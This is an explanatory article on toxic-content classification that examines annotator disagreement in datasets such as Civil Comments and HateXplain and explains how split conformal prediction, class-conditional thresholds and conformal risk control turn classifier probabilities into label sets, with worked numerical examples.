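# Conformal prediction sets in toxic-content classification, and whether their size follows human disagreement

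## What does a toxicity classifier predict when people disagree about what is toxic?

A toxicity classifier is a program that reads a comment and estimates how likely it is to be toxic. News sites and online forums use these programs because they receive far more text than their moderators can read. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines "toxic" as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation", and calls the judgment inherently subjective. People can disagree about whether a comment is toxic because the definition depends on how someone would react to it.

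Most current classifiers are neural networks that convert a comment into a list of numbers and compute from them a single real number, z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a value between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability of the label "toxic". The predicted probability of "non-toxic" is one minus that value, so a comment might get 0.83 for "toxic" and 0.17 for "non-toxic". The comment is then classified as toxic if its "toxic" probability reaches a chosen cut-off. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, use a cut-off of 0.5, but a site could use a lower one if its operators worry more about abuse than censorship.

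The classifier learns from comments that people have already labeled. Several annotators, often crowd workers, judge whether each comment is toxic. The share who call it toxic is the comment's toxic fraction. Developers usually train the classifier only on the majority label, which is the label most annotators chose, so a comment that seven out of ten annotators called toxic gets the same label as one that all ten called toxic.

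A classifier trained on majority labels estimates how a vote would turn out, which is different from the share of people who would call a comment toxic. Suppose that 70% of all possible annotators would call a certain kind of comment toxic, and that each comment is labeled toxic if at least five of ten randomly drawn annotators vote that way. About 95% of such comments will be labeled toxic in the training data, so a classifier that has learned these labels perfectly should return about 0.95. A classifier that learned equally well from the fraction of toxic votes would return 0.7.

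### The Civil Comments data

Studying disagreement requires data that keep the annotators' votes. The best-known dataset of this kind is Civil Comments, also called Jigsaw Unintended Bias. It contains about two million comments from a commenting plugin of the same name, used by independent news sites. According to the dataset card from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the comments appeared from 2015 to 2017 on about 50 English-language sites. When the platform shut down in 2017, it left its public comments in an open archive, and Jigsaw, a sister organisation of Google that works on online abuse, had crowd workers label them.

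Annotators chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, describe the toxic fraction as the share of raters who chose either of the two toxic options, and a comment counts as toxic when this fraction is at least one half. A "hard to say" answer therefore has the same effect as "not toxic". Two "toxic" and two "hard to say" answers give the same fraction as two "toxic" and two "not toxic", although the raters in the first case disagree less. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of the comments are toxic under this rule.

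Most comments have few raters. Of the 1.25 million comments that Yue and Vance studied, 66% had exactly four. Others have hundreds, and some researchers work only with the heavily annotated comments.

To measure how well one rater represents the rest, Yue and Vance drew one rater at random for each comment and compared that vote with the majority vote of the comment's other raters. The single rater flagged 59.5% of the comments that the others called toxic and 6.5% of those they called non-toxic. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43. Because toxic comments are rare, these rates imply that the majority agreed with only about four in ten of the single rater's toxic votes. Some of the mismatch surely arises because the majority vote is itself unreliable, since for a comment with four raters it comes from only three people.

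### Putting a number on disagreement

Villate-Castillo and colleagues measure disagreement by how far the toxic fraction f lies from an even split:

disagreement score = 1 − 2·|f − 0.5|

The score is 0 when the annotators are unanimous and 1 when they divide evenly. It equals twice the share of annotators on the losing side, so halving it gives the size of the minority. The other common measure is the binary entropy of the toxic fraction, a quantity from information theory that expresses how unpredictable a single vote is:

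H(f) = −f·log₂ f − (1 − f)·log₂(1 − f)

Entropy also runs from 0 to 1.

| Votes (toxic–non-toxic) | Toxic fraction | Disagreement score | Binary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Villate-Castillo and colleagues prefer the disagreement score because entropy hardly distinguishes the most disputed comments from one another. A 6–4 vote has an entropy of 0.97, almost the same as an even split, while its disagreement score is 0.8. However, both measures rank comments in the same order, so the choice between them affects ordinary correlations and averages but not analyses based on rank.

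The small number of votes is a more serious problem. Three annotators can only vote 3–0 or 2–1, so the disagreement score can only be 0 or 0.67. Suppose 80% of people would call a comment toxic, which gives it a true score of 0.4. The chance that three random annotators all agree is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so about half the time the comment will score 0, even though one person in five would disagree with the majority. The table extends the calculation to more raters and to a comment that divides the public evenly.

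| Raters | Possible scores | Chance that the 80% comment looks unanimous | Average score of the 80% comment (true value 0.40) | Average score of the evenly split comment (true value 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 0.67 | 52% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 41% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0, 0.2, … 1 | 11% | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Small panels thus make the score noisy and also lower it, most of all for the comments that are truly the most disputed. Both problems remain even with ten raters. A classifier's behaviour will therefore tend to correlate less strongly with the measured score than with what people at large think. Small panels also make the majority label less reliable. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, the majority of a three-person panel will label it non-toxic about 35% of the time. Villate-Castillo and colleagues repeat earlier advice to collect at least 12 to 15 annotations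 per item, but few comments in Civil Comments have that many.

### Why annotators split

Raters can split 7–3 on a text for different reasons. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) traces disagreement about online toxicity to differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear instructions and randomness. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a scheme by Sandri and colleagues that separates sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. They found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language.

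Sometimes the text itself causes the disagreement, and sarcasm is a standard example. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) quotes a comment from Civil Comments that begins "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of its raters called toxic. The other raters evidently did not read the sarcastic thanks as an insult, or did not think the insult was bad enough to call toxic.

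Civil Comments has a known weakness: its annotators saw each comment without the one it replied to. In a later project, other raters judged about 9,900 of the replies with the earlier comment in view. Yue and Vance report that these raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% under the original labels. Context may not explain the whole drop, since the raters were different people. But the gap is large, and it suggests that annotators who lack the same information can also agree on the wrong label, an error that no measure of disagreement would show.

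Some disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxicity judgments, reports a manual review of some of its annotators' disagreements. The categories include plain error and cases where the answers differ but both are correct. Telling these apart took slow rereading, and vote counts alone can't distinguish an accidental click from a considered dissent.

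The remaining cause of disagreement is annotators' background and values, and there is firmer evidence that this cause is systematic. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that annotators who belonged to the group a text was about gave significantly different toxicity ratings from annotators who did not. For texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, annotators from outside the group gave the higher ratings. In Civil Comments, African American and LGBTQ raters instead found comments more toxic than a control pool did, according to a summary in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023). These results don't contradict each other, because the comments and the recruiting differed, but they do mean that one cannot correct for an annotator's background by adding a fixed amount to the rating.

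Can one tell a person who is unsure from a person who simply holds another view? Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, propose asking annotators how confident they are. They used 90 German sentences about women, which 43 participants had rated for hatefulness from 1 to 7, adding a confidence rating from 1 to 5 each time. For every rating, the researchers computed how far it lay from the average of everyone else's ratings of that sentence. Crossing this distance with confidence gives four groups:

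| | Close to the others | Far from the others |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | collective opinion: 1,137 ratings | subjective opinion: 881 |
| Low confidence | collective uncertainty: 775 | subjective uncertainty: 570 |

Confident participants gave varied ratings to the sentence "Equality is a human rights issue", while the varied ratings of "The Gender-Pay-Gap is not a problem of sexism" more often came from participants who were unsure. About 61% of the ratings that were far from the others were made with high confidence, which is evidence against treating dissent as mere hesitation. The exact figure is only a rough guide, because "high" and "low" are relative to each participant's own average, so a different cutoff would give a different share, and because the participants rated a small set of sentences on a single theme. Nearly all toxicity datasets, including Civil Comments, lack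 confidence ratings.

In the HateXplain dataset, three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had votes only for hate speech and offensive, so all three annotators considered the post at least offensive but disagreed about whether it was hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that annotators have different thresholds for hate speech.

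Muhumuza and colleagues also argue against carelessness as the cause of these disagreements. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels for these boundary posts, 58.2% had highlights that overlapped by at least half, measured as the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have read the post and weighed the same evidence differently. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out noise with three annotators per post, since a 2–1 vote may come from one person's misreading.

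The 42.6% also depends on the set of labels. If hate speech and offensive both counted as toxic, the annotators of those 405 posts would be unanimous, and the data would no longer show their disagreement. A disagreement score for toxic against non-toxic measures only disagreement about whether a post is toxic.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained classifiers on the posts, using the language model BERT. The version trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80.1% of the unanimous test posts and 57.9% of the disputed ones. When it was wrong about posts at the hate/offensive boundary, it still gave its answer an average probability of 0.71. Training on the vote shares instead barely changed accuracy on disputed posts, which was 57.7%. Another version learned a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged them. This lowered the average probability on boundary errors to 0.495,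 but it also lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 54.5%.

The classifier is only partly responsible for its low accuracy on disputed posts, because the label it is meant to predict is often decided by a 2–1 vote. If two thirds of people favour one of two labels, a new group of three would reverse that vote about one time in four. The classifier's confidence is more informative than its accuracy, because it can be fairly high even on posts that people disagree about.

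### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the case. If half of all readers find a joke insulting, more training data will not make them agree. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. For example, a classifier may be uncertain about a new slur even though every annotator recognises it and they all agree on the label. Villate-Castillo and colleagues link annotator disagreement to aleatoric uncertainty. This link is useful but imperfect, since some disagreement comes from careless votes, and raters who disagree because they cannot see the parent comment might agree once they could read it. Yadav cautions against reading the toxic fraction as a risk of error. A fraction of 0.5 means that the value judgment is contested, not that removing the comment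 has a 50% chance of being objectively wrong.

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into sets of labels that contain the correct label at a chosen rate. Some comments get a set with both "toxic" and "non-toxic" in it, and Villate-Castillo and colleagues send these to a human moderator. Are these the comments that people disagree about, or the ones that a particular classifier is likely to get wrong?

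## How does conformal prediction turn a score into a set of labels?

The user of conformal prediction chooses a tolerated miss rate α, and the resulting sets contain the correct label at least 1 − α of the time. If α is 0.1, that minimum, called the target coverage, is 90%. According to the historical notes in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of the method in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and their students developed it over the following years.

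The original version of conformal prediction retrains the model for every label that a new case might have. A neural network that sorts comments into toxic and non-toxic would need two training runs per comment. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which trains the model only once and is now the most widely used version.

### The procedure

Split conformal prediction has five steps:

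1. Train the classifier on one part of the labelled comments.
2. Hold out n other labelled comments as the calibration set.
3. Give each calibration comment a nonconformity score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the comment's true label.
4. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
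5. For a new comment, compute the score of each possible label and include every label whose score is at most q̂.

A comment's "true label" is the label the dataset gives it, which for toxicity is usually the label most annotators chose. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong about the comment. For example, if the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 0.83, the comment's score is 0.17 if its true label is toxic and 0.83 if its true label is non-toxic.

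The calibration comments must not come from the classifier's training data. A classifier usually fits its training comments better than other comments, so a threshold computed from their scores would be too low, and the sets would miss the correct label too often. The calibration set does not have to be large. Angelopoulos and Bates use 500 cases in the opening example of *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), and in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), Campos, Farinhas and colleagues consider about 1,000 reasonable for most purposes.

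The procedure works with any nonconformity score. The one-minus-probability score is often called LAC, after *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016). Sadinle and colleagues proved that if the probabilities are exactly right, including every label above a fixed probability gives the smallest average set size of any method with the same coverage. Real classifiers' probabilities are not exactly right, so their sets may be larger than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

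### An example with 19 calibration comments

Take n = 19 and α = 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose the sorted scores are:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.34, 0.43, 0.56, 0.70, 0.91

The 18th is 0.70, so q̂ = 0.70. Now three new comments arrive, with toxic probabilities of 0.95, 0.62 and 0.12.

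| Toxic probability | Score of "toxic" | Score of "non-toxic" | Labels with a score of at most 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | toxic |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | toxic, non-toxic |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | non-toxic |

The first and third comments get singleton sets, which contain one label each. The second gets a two-label set, although an ordinary classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would label it toxic.

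A significance test gives the same sets. A label's p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's own score, all divided by n + 1. The set includes every label whose p-value is greater than α. For the 0.95 comment, no calibration score reaches the 0.95 of "non-toxic", so that label has a p-value of 1/20 = 0.05 and is excluded. For the 0.62 comment, "non-toxic" has a p-value of 3/20 = 0.15 and "toxic" has 5/20 = 0.25, so the set includes both.

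The test excludes a label when correct labels rarely fit their comments as badly as that label fits the new comment. A two-label set means that the test could not rule out either label, which is much weaker than evidence that both are reasonable answers.

### Two-label sets and empty sets

With only two labels, the whole procedure reduces to a simple rule. Let p be the toxic probability. The score of "toxic" is 1 − p and the score of "non-toxic" is p, so:

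- "toxic" enters the set when p ≥ 1 − q̂
- "non-toxic" enters the set when p ≤ q̂

Both labels therefore enter exactly when p lies between 1 − q̂ and q̂. In the example that band runs from 0.30 to 0.70.

If q̂ is below 0.5, then 1 − q̂ is greater than q̂, so no probability can satisfy both conditions and no set can contain both labels. A comment whose toxic probability lies strictly between q̂ and 1 − q̂ satisfies neither condition and gets an empty set. For example, suppose a better classifier had produced a threshold of 0.35. A comment with a toxic probability of 0.62 would have a score of 0.38 for the toxic label and 0.62 for the non-toxic label. Both scores are above 0.35, so the set would be empty.

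| Threshold | Set for low p | Set for middling p | Set for high p |
|---|---|---|---|
| q̂ = 0.70 | below 0.30: non-toxic | 0.30 to 0.70: both labels | above 0.70: toxic |
| q̂ = 0.35 | up to 0.35: non-toxic | between 0.35 and 0.65: no label | 0.65 and above: toxic |

Sadinle and colleagues show that fixed thresholds cannot produce both two-label sets and empty sets, even if each class has its own threshold. Let t₁ and t₂ be the lowest probabilities at which the two labels enter the set. A comment's two probabilities add up to 1, so a two-label set requires t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1, while an empty set requires t₁ + t₂ > 1.

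Empty sets and two-label sets can both appear in the same results if the threshold changes between runs. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a two-class example with α = 0.02 in which 200 runs gave 166 singleton sets, 33 two-label sets and one empty set. The score in that example rises whenever the label's probability falls, so a single threshold could not have produced both empty and two-label sets.

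Whether q̂ falls below 0.5 depends on the classifier's accuracy. A calibration comment scores below 0.5 exactly when its true label got more than half the probability, which means the classifier would have labelled it correctly with an ordinary cut-off of 0.5. So q̂ is below 0.5 if the classifier is right about at least k of the n calibration comments. In the example, it is right about 16 and k is 18, so two-label sets occur. Roughly, two-label sets appear when accuracy is below the target coverage, and empty sets appear when it is above.

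Only 8% of comments in the Civil Comments dataset are toxic by majority vote, so labelling every comment non-toxic would be right 92% of the time. If a classifier is at least that accurate, and a researcher calibrates it on a large random sample with α = 0.1, no set will contain both labels. To get two-label sets, the researcher has to set a higher coverage target, calibrate on a more balanced sample or compute the sets in another way.

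Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat both empty sets and two-label sets as refusals to classify. They call a two-label set an ambiguity rejection, because the method cannot confidently distinguish between the labels, and an empty set a novelty rejection, because neither label fits well.

That distinction does not work for the one-minus-probability score with two labels. The 0.62 comment got both labels when the threshold was 0.70 and none when it was 0.35, although neither the comment nor the classifier's estimate had changed. A comment unlike anything in the training data would get an empty set only if the classifier happened to give it a toxic probability near 0.5. If that probability were 0.03, the comment would get the singleton set "non-toxic". Sadinle and colleagues give a three-class example in which the empty region includes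 ambiguous cases, where two or three classes have nearly equal probabilities.

A common fix for empty sets is to add the most probable label to each one. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), a paper on object detection, notes that this preserves the guarantee, because adding a label to a set cannot remove the correct one. With two labels and q̂ below 0.5, every comment then gets a set containing only the ordinary classifier's prediction, so coverage equals the classifier's accuracy.

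### Set size as a cut-off on the model's probability

When q̂ is at least 0.5, a comment gets both labels exactly when the larger of its two probabilities is at most q̂. If q̂ is 0.70, for example, a comment gets a single label only when the classifier gives that label a probability above 0.70. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trace essentially this rule to Chow, who showed in 1957 that the best way to refuse doubtful cases is to reject those whose highest probability falls below a fixed value. Conformal prediction adds a way to choose that value so that the sets reach a stated coverage.

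The two-label set therefore contains only part of the information in the classifier's probability. Comments at 0.51 and 0.69 get the same set, while comments at 0.69 and 0.71 get different ones. Changing α widens or narrows the band but doesn't change any comment's probability. Two-label sets can pick out disputed comments only if the classifier gives those comments middling probabilities.

With more than two labels, the top label's probability is less closely tied to the size of the prediction set. A classifier that gives its top label a probability of 0.4 may spread the remaining 0.6 over two other labels or over ten, so the number of labels in the set can differ.

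### Why the sets reach the target coverage

The proof assumes only that the calibration comments and the new comment, each with its label, are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are comments drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive, although these are not independent, because a comment drawn once cannot be drawn again.

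Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new comment's true label. Sₙ₊₁ has a definite value, but we don't know it when we build the set. By step 5 of the procedure, the set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂.

The classifier was trained on other data, so it applies the same fixed rule to all n + 1 comments. Because the comments are exchangeable, their scores are too. If no two scores are equal, the new comment's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

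The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. If the new score lies below it, at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than the new one, so the new score has rank k or lower. If the new score lies above the threshold, at least k calibration scores are smaller, and its rank is k + 1 or higher. The true label is therefore in the set exactly when the new score has one of the k lowest ranks, which happens with probability k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up,

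1 − α ≤ k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 19 calibration comments, the new score can have 20 ranks and 18 of them lead to coverage, so the probability is exactly 90%.

The formula for k uses n + 1 because it counts the new comment along with the n calibration comments. With 20 calibration comments and a target of 90%, the formula gives the 19th smallest score and a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. Taking 90% of 20 would give the 18th smallest score and a coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%. If the calibration set is very small, k can be greater than n, and then there is no kth smallest score. In that case the method sets q̂ to infinity and gives every comment both labels. A target of 90% needs at least 9 calibration comments to avoid this, and a target of 99% needs at least 99.

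Tied scores can push coverage above the target, though the lower bound still holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the excess is at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. This excess can be noticeable if a classifier repeatedly returns the same few probabilities. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties.

The proof doesn't require a good classifier. Suppose a classifier picks its toxic probability at random between 0 and 1, without using the comment's text. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the threshold will be about 0.90, so the 80% of comments with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.90 get both labels. The other 20% get a single label, which is wrong half the time if the correct label is unrelated to the random number. The sets therefore miss the correct label for 10% of all comments, which is the rate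 set by α.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all new comments and all calibration sets that might have been drawn. It does not mean that the set for a given comment has a 90% chance of being right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied papers sometimes describe split conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the common mistake of reading a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value. Coverage can be well above 90% for one kind of comment and well below it for another. The overall rate with any one calibration set will also usually differ somewhat from 90%.

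A better algorithm would not remove this limit. Sadinle and colleagues cite a result by Lei and Wasserman that, for data with continuous features, a method that guaranteed the target coverage for every input, whatever the distribution of the data, would have to return all the labels.

The guarantee also does not apply to singleton sets taken by themselves. As Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues observe, in a two-class problem a two-label set is always correct and an empty set is always an error. When there are no empty sets, all the misses must therefore fall on the singletons. Suppose 40% of comments get both labels and the overall miss rate is 10%. Then 10 of every 60 singleton sets are wrong, or one in six. A moderator who took "90% coverage" to mean that nine in ten single labels are correct would be relying on them too much. If some sets are empty, one first subtracts their share from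 the miss rate:

error rate among singletons = (overall miss rate − share of empty sets) / share of singletons

Coverage can be much lower for rare classes than it is overall. In Civil Comments, giving every comment the set "non-toxic" would cover 92% of the majority labels but miss every toxic comment. Sadinle and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes that make up 95% and 5% of cases, represented by bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart. The best sets for 90% overall coverage contain the correct label for about 94% of the common class but only about 9% of the rare one. Using a separate threshold for each class can correct this, though it usually makes the sets larger.

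### When the data drift

Randomly splitting an archive into calibration and test comments makes them exchangeable, so coverage on the test comments should be close to the target. This is a useful check that the code works, but it is weak evidence about coverage on a live forum, where the calibration comments are older than the ones being classified.

Since the Civil Comments platform shut down in 2017, people have started arguing about new topics and using new insults, and some misspell insults on purpose to get past filters. If 10% of true labels scored above 0.70 when the threshold was computed and 20% do now, coverage has dropped from 90% to 80%, because the threshold is still 0.70.

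A drop in coverage may not be visible in the sets. If the classifier does not recognise a new slur, it may give a comment containing it a toxic probability of 0.05, and the comment's set will contain only "non-toxic". The share of two-label sets can stay the same or fall while errors increase. Someone has to label recent comments to detect the drop.

There is a bound on how much coverage drift can cost. Campos and colleagues present a theorem by Barber and others that compares the original sequence of comments with the sequence in which the new comment has changed places with the i-th calibration comment. The difference between the two is the total variation distance, dᵢ, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If all calibration comments count equally, then

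coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1)

For exchangeable comments, a swap changes nothing, so every distance is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary guarantee. If each distance is at most 0.05, coverage is at least 85% for a target of 90%. The bound is hard to use in practice because nobody can measure these distances without knowing how the data have changed. It mainly shows that a small drift can reduce coverage only by a limited amount, and that giving more weight to calibration comments that resemble the new ones helps.

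Other methods adjust the threshold continually in response to misses, which requires a steady supply of correct labels. A simpler remedy is to calibrate again. Hullman and colleagues point out that the training and calibration data do not have to come from the same distribution. A site can therefore keep its old classifier, have annotators label a random sample of recent comments, and compute a new threshold q̂. This restores the guarantee as long as new comments resemble that sample. If the classifier has become less accurate, the new threshold will usually be higher, and once it is above 0.5, more comments will get both labels.

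## Which choices make the sets larger or smaller?

A designer can change the number of two-label sets without modifying the classifier, most simply by changing α. The table reuses the 19 calibration scores from the earlier example, in which the classifier was right about 16 of the 19 comments (84%). The score is still one minus the label's probability, called the basic score from here on.

| α | Threshold q̂ | Toxic probabilities that do not get a single label | Set for a comment at 0.62 |
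|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.09 to 0.91: both labels | toxic, non-toxic |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70: both labels | toxic, non-toxic |
| 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.56: both labels | toxic |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | between 0.43 and 0.57: no label | toxic |

As the coverage target falls below the classifier's accuracy, empty sets replace the two-label sets. A breast cancer example in *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) shows this on real data. The target was 80%, and the single labels were very rarely wrong. Almost 19% of the sets were empty and none contained both labels, so nearly all the misses were empty sets.

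With the basic score, almost every comment gets a singleton set when the target coverage equals the classifier's accuracy. Other scores may have no target at which this happens. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues scored each label by the distance to the nearest example with that label. A case can be close to examples of both labels or of neither, and on one dataset no value of α gave singleton sets to more than about 40% of cases.

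### The mix of toxic and non-toxic comments

Raising the coverage target can change every set from one label to two, even when the classifier ignores the text. For example, a classifier might give every comment in unfiltered Civil Comments, where about 92% are non-toxic, a toxic probability of 0.08. In a large calibration set, about 92% of the scores would then be 0.08, from the non-toxic comments, and the other 8% would be 0.92, from the toxic ones. At a 90% target, the threshold would be 0.08 and every comment would get the set "non-toxic". At a 95% target, the threshold would be 0.92 and every comment would get both labels.

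The choice of sample affects set size just as much. Suppose a better classifier catches 60% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 3% of non-toxic ones. Its accuracy on the original mix is 94%, so a 90% target produces no two-label sets. On a sample with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, its accuracy is 78.5%, and the same target produces many. The guarantee then applies to balanced samples, not to the forum's ordinary traffic.

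### A separate threshold for each class

Class-conditional conformal prediction protects the rare toxic class by calibrating each class separately. As Angelopoulos and Bates describe it, the designer groups the calibration comments by true label and computes a threshold, q̂, for each group. A new comment's true label is unknown, so the procedure tries each label in turn and compares its score with that label's threshold.

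Take 99 non-toxic and 9 toxic calibration comments, which is close to the proportion in Civil Comments, and α = 0.1. Suppose the classifier gave these toxic probabilities:

- the 9 toxic comments: 0.95, 0.90, 0.82, 0.65, 0.50, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10
- 90 of the non-toxic comments: at most 0.20, with the highest exactly 0.20
- the other 9 non-toxic comments: 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70

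A single threshold is the 99th smallest of all 108 scores. With a separate threshold for each class, the non-toxic threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 scores and the toxic threshold is the largest of 9.

| | One threshold | One threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| q̂ | 0.35 | 0.20 for non-toxic, 0.90 for toxic |
| "non-toxic" enters when p is | at most 0.35 | at most 0.20 |
| "toxic" enters when p is | at least 0.65 | at least 0.10 |
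| Non-toxic comments covered | 95 of 99 | 90 of 99 |
| Toxic comments covered | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Comments without a single label | between 0.35 and 0.65: no label | 0.10 to 0.20: both labels |

Separate thresholds bring back two-label sets, but for comments with a low toxicity probability rather than those near 0.50. A comment at 0.15 gets both labels, even though the classifier gives "non-toxic" a probability of 85%. A comment at 0.50 gets only "toxic", because few non-toxic calibration comments had a toxicity probability that high. A moderator who reviews two-label sets will therefore see different comments than under a single threshold.

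The toxic threshold in this example also depends on one comment. If the lowest of the nine had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10, perhaps because it was mislabeled, the two-label band would run from 0.01 to 0.20. On a forum where most comments have low toxic probabilities, most of them could fall in that band.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a similar method for groups that can be identified from the input. A site could, for example, calibrate separately on comments that mention a religion. The group is known before the set is built, so the same threshold applies to both labels of a comment.

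Angelopoulos and Bates calibrate their toxicity example using only non-toxic comments. The threshold is the k-th smallest toxic probability among those comments, and the system flags any new comment above it, with k chosen so that, on average, at most a share α of future non-toxic comments are flagged. They applied this to comments in several languages from Wikipedia talk pages, using a BERT-based model called Detoxify. At α = 0.1, the system flagged 70% of the toxic comments.

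This design never produces a two-label set, since it either flags a comment or doesn't. It also doesn't guarantee that 70% of toxic comments will be flagged. If the same rates held on a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, 1,000 comments would yield 56 correct flags and about 92 false ones.

### Limiting an average loss

A coverage requirement counts every miss equally. Conformal risk control, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), instead limits the average of a loss that the designer chooses. The loss must have an upper bound and must never rise when a set gains labels. One such loss is the share of true labels that the set leaves out. If a comment is an insult, obscene and a threat, and its set contains only two of these labels, the loss is 1/3. A requirement to include every true label would count this as a complete miss.

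Let t be the setting that makes the sets larger, and R(t) the average loss on n calibration comments. The method picks the smallest t for which

(n·R(t) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added B is the new comment's loss, assumed to be the worst possible. With 1,000 calibration comments, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss may be at most 0.0991. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

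Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the missed-label version on photographs that could contain any of 80 kinds of object. With α = 0.1 and 4,000 calibration images, the sets left out 9.96% of the true labels on average over 1,000 random splits. These sets are never larger than sets built with the same scores and α to cover all of an image's labels, because missing some of an image's labels counts as a smaller error than missing all of them.

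Most comments in toxicity data have no toxic label, so the share of missed labels for each of them is zero divided by zero. If the designer counts these comments as zero loss and 8% of comments are toxic, the average loss can't exceed 8%, so a limit of 10% would allow an empty set for every comment. Calibrating on toxic comments alone avoids this problem, but the guarantee then applies only to toxic comments.

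The error rate among singletons, which a moderator might care about most, does not fit the method. Raising the threshold turns some singletons into two-label sets, and the remaining singletons may be wrong more or less often than before. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise in this way, the true average may come arbitrarily close to B. For errors among confident predictions, Angelopoulos and Bates start from the strictest cut-off and lower it while a cautious upper estimate of the error rate stays below α. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a wider class of such losses, including cases where several settings are chosen at once.

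### Severity scales and adaptive scores

Some moderation systems use more than two labels, such as a scale running from "not toxic" through "mild" and "severe" to "extreme". The basic score can then give odd results. Consider two comments, with each one's four probabilities in descending order:

- comment A: 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05
- comment B: 0.50, 0.18, 0.17, 0.15

With a basic threshold of 0.80, a label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.20. Comment A gets two labels and comment B gets only one, although the classifier's prediction is less certain for B.

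Adaptive prediction sets (APS) score each label by adding its probability to those of all likelier labels. For comment A the scores are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. The procedure adds labels to the set, starting with the likeliest, until the score reaches q̂. With q̂ = 0.90, comment A gets three labels and comment B gets all four. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend APS because the basic score, though it gives small sets on average, tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy cases too often.

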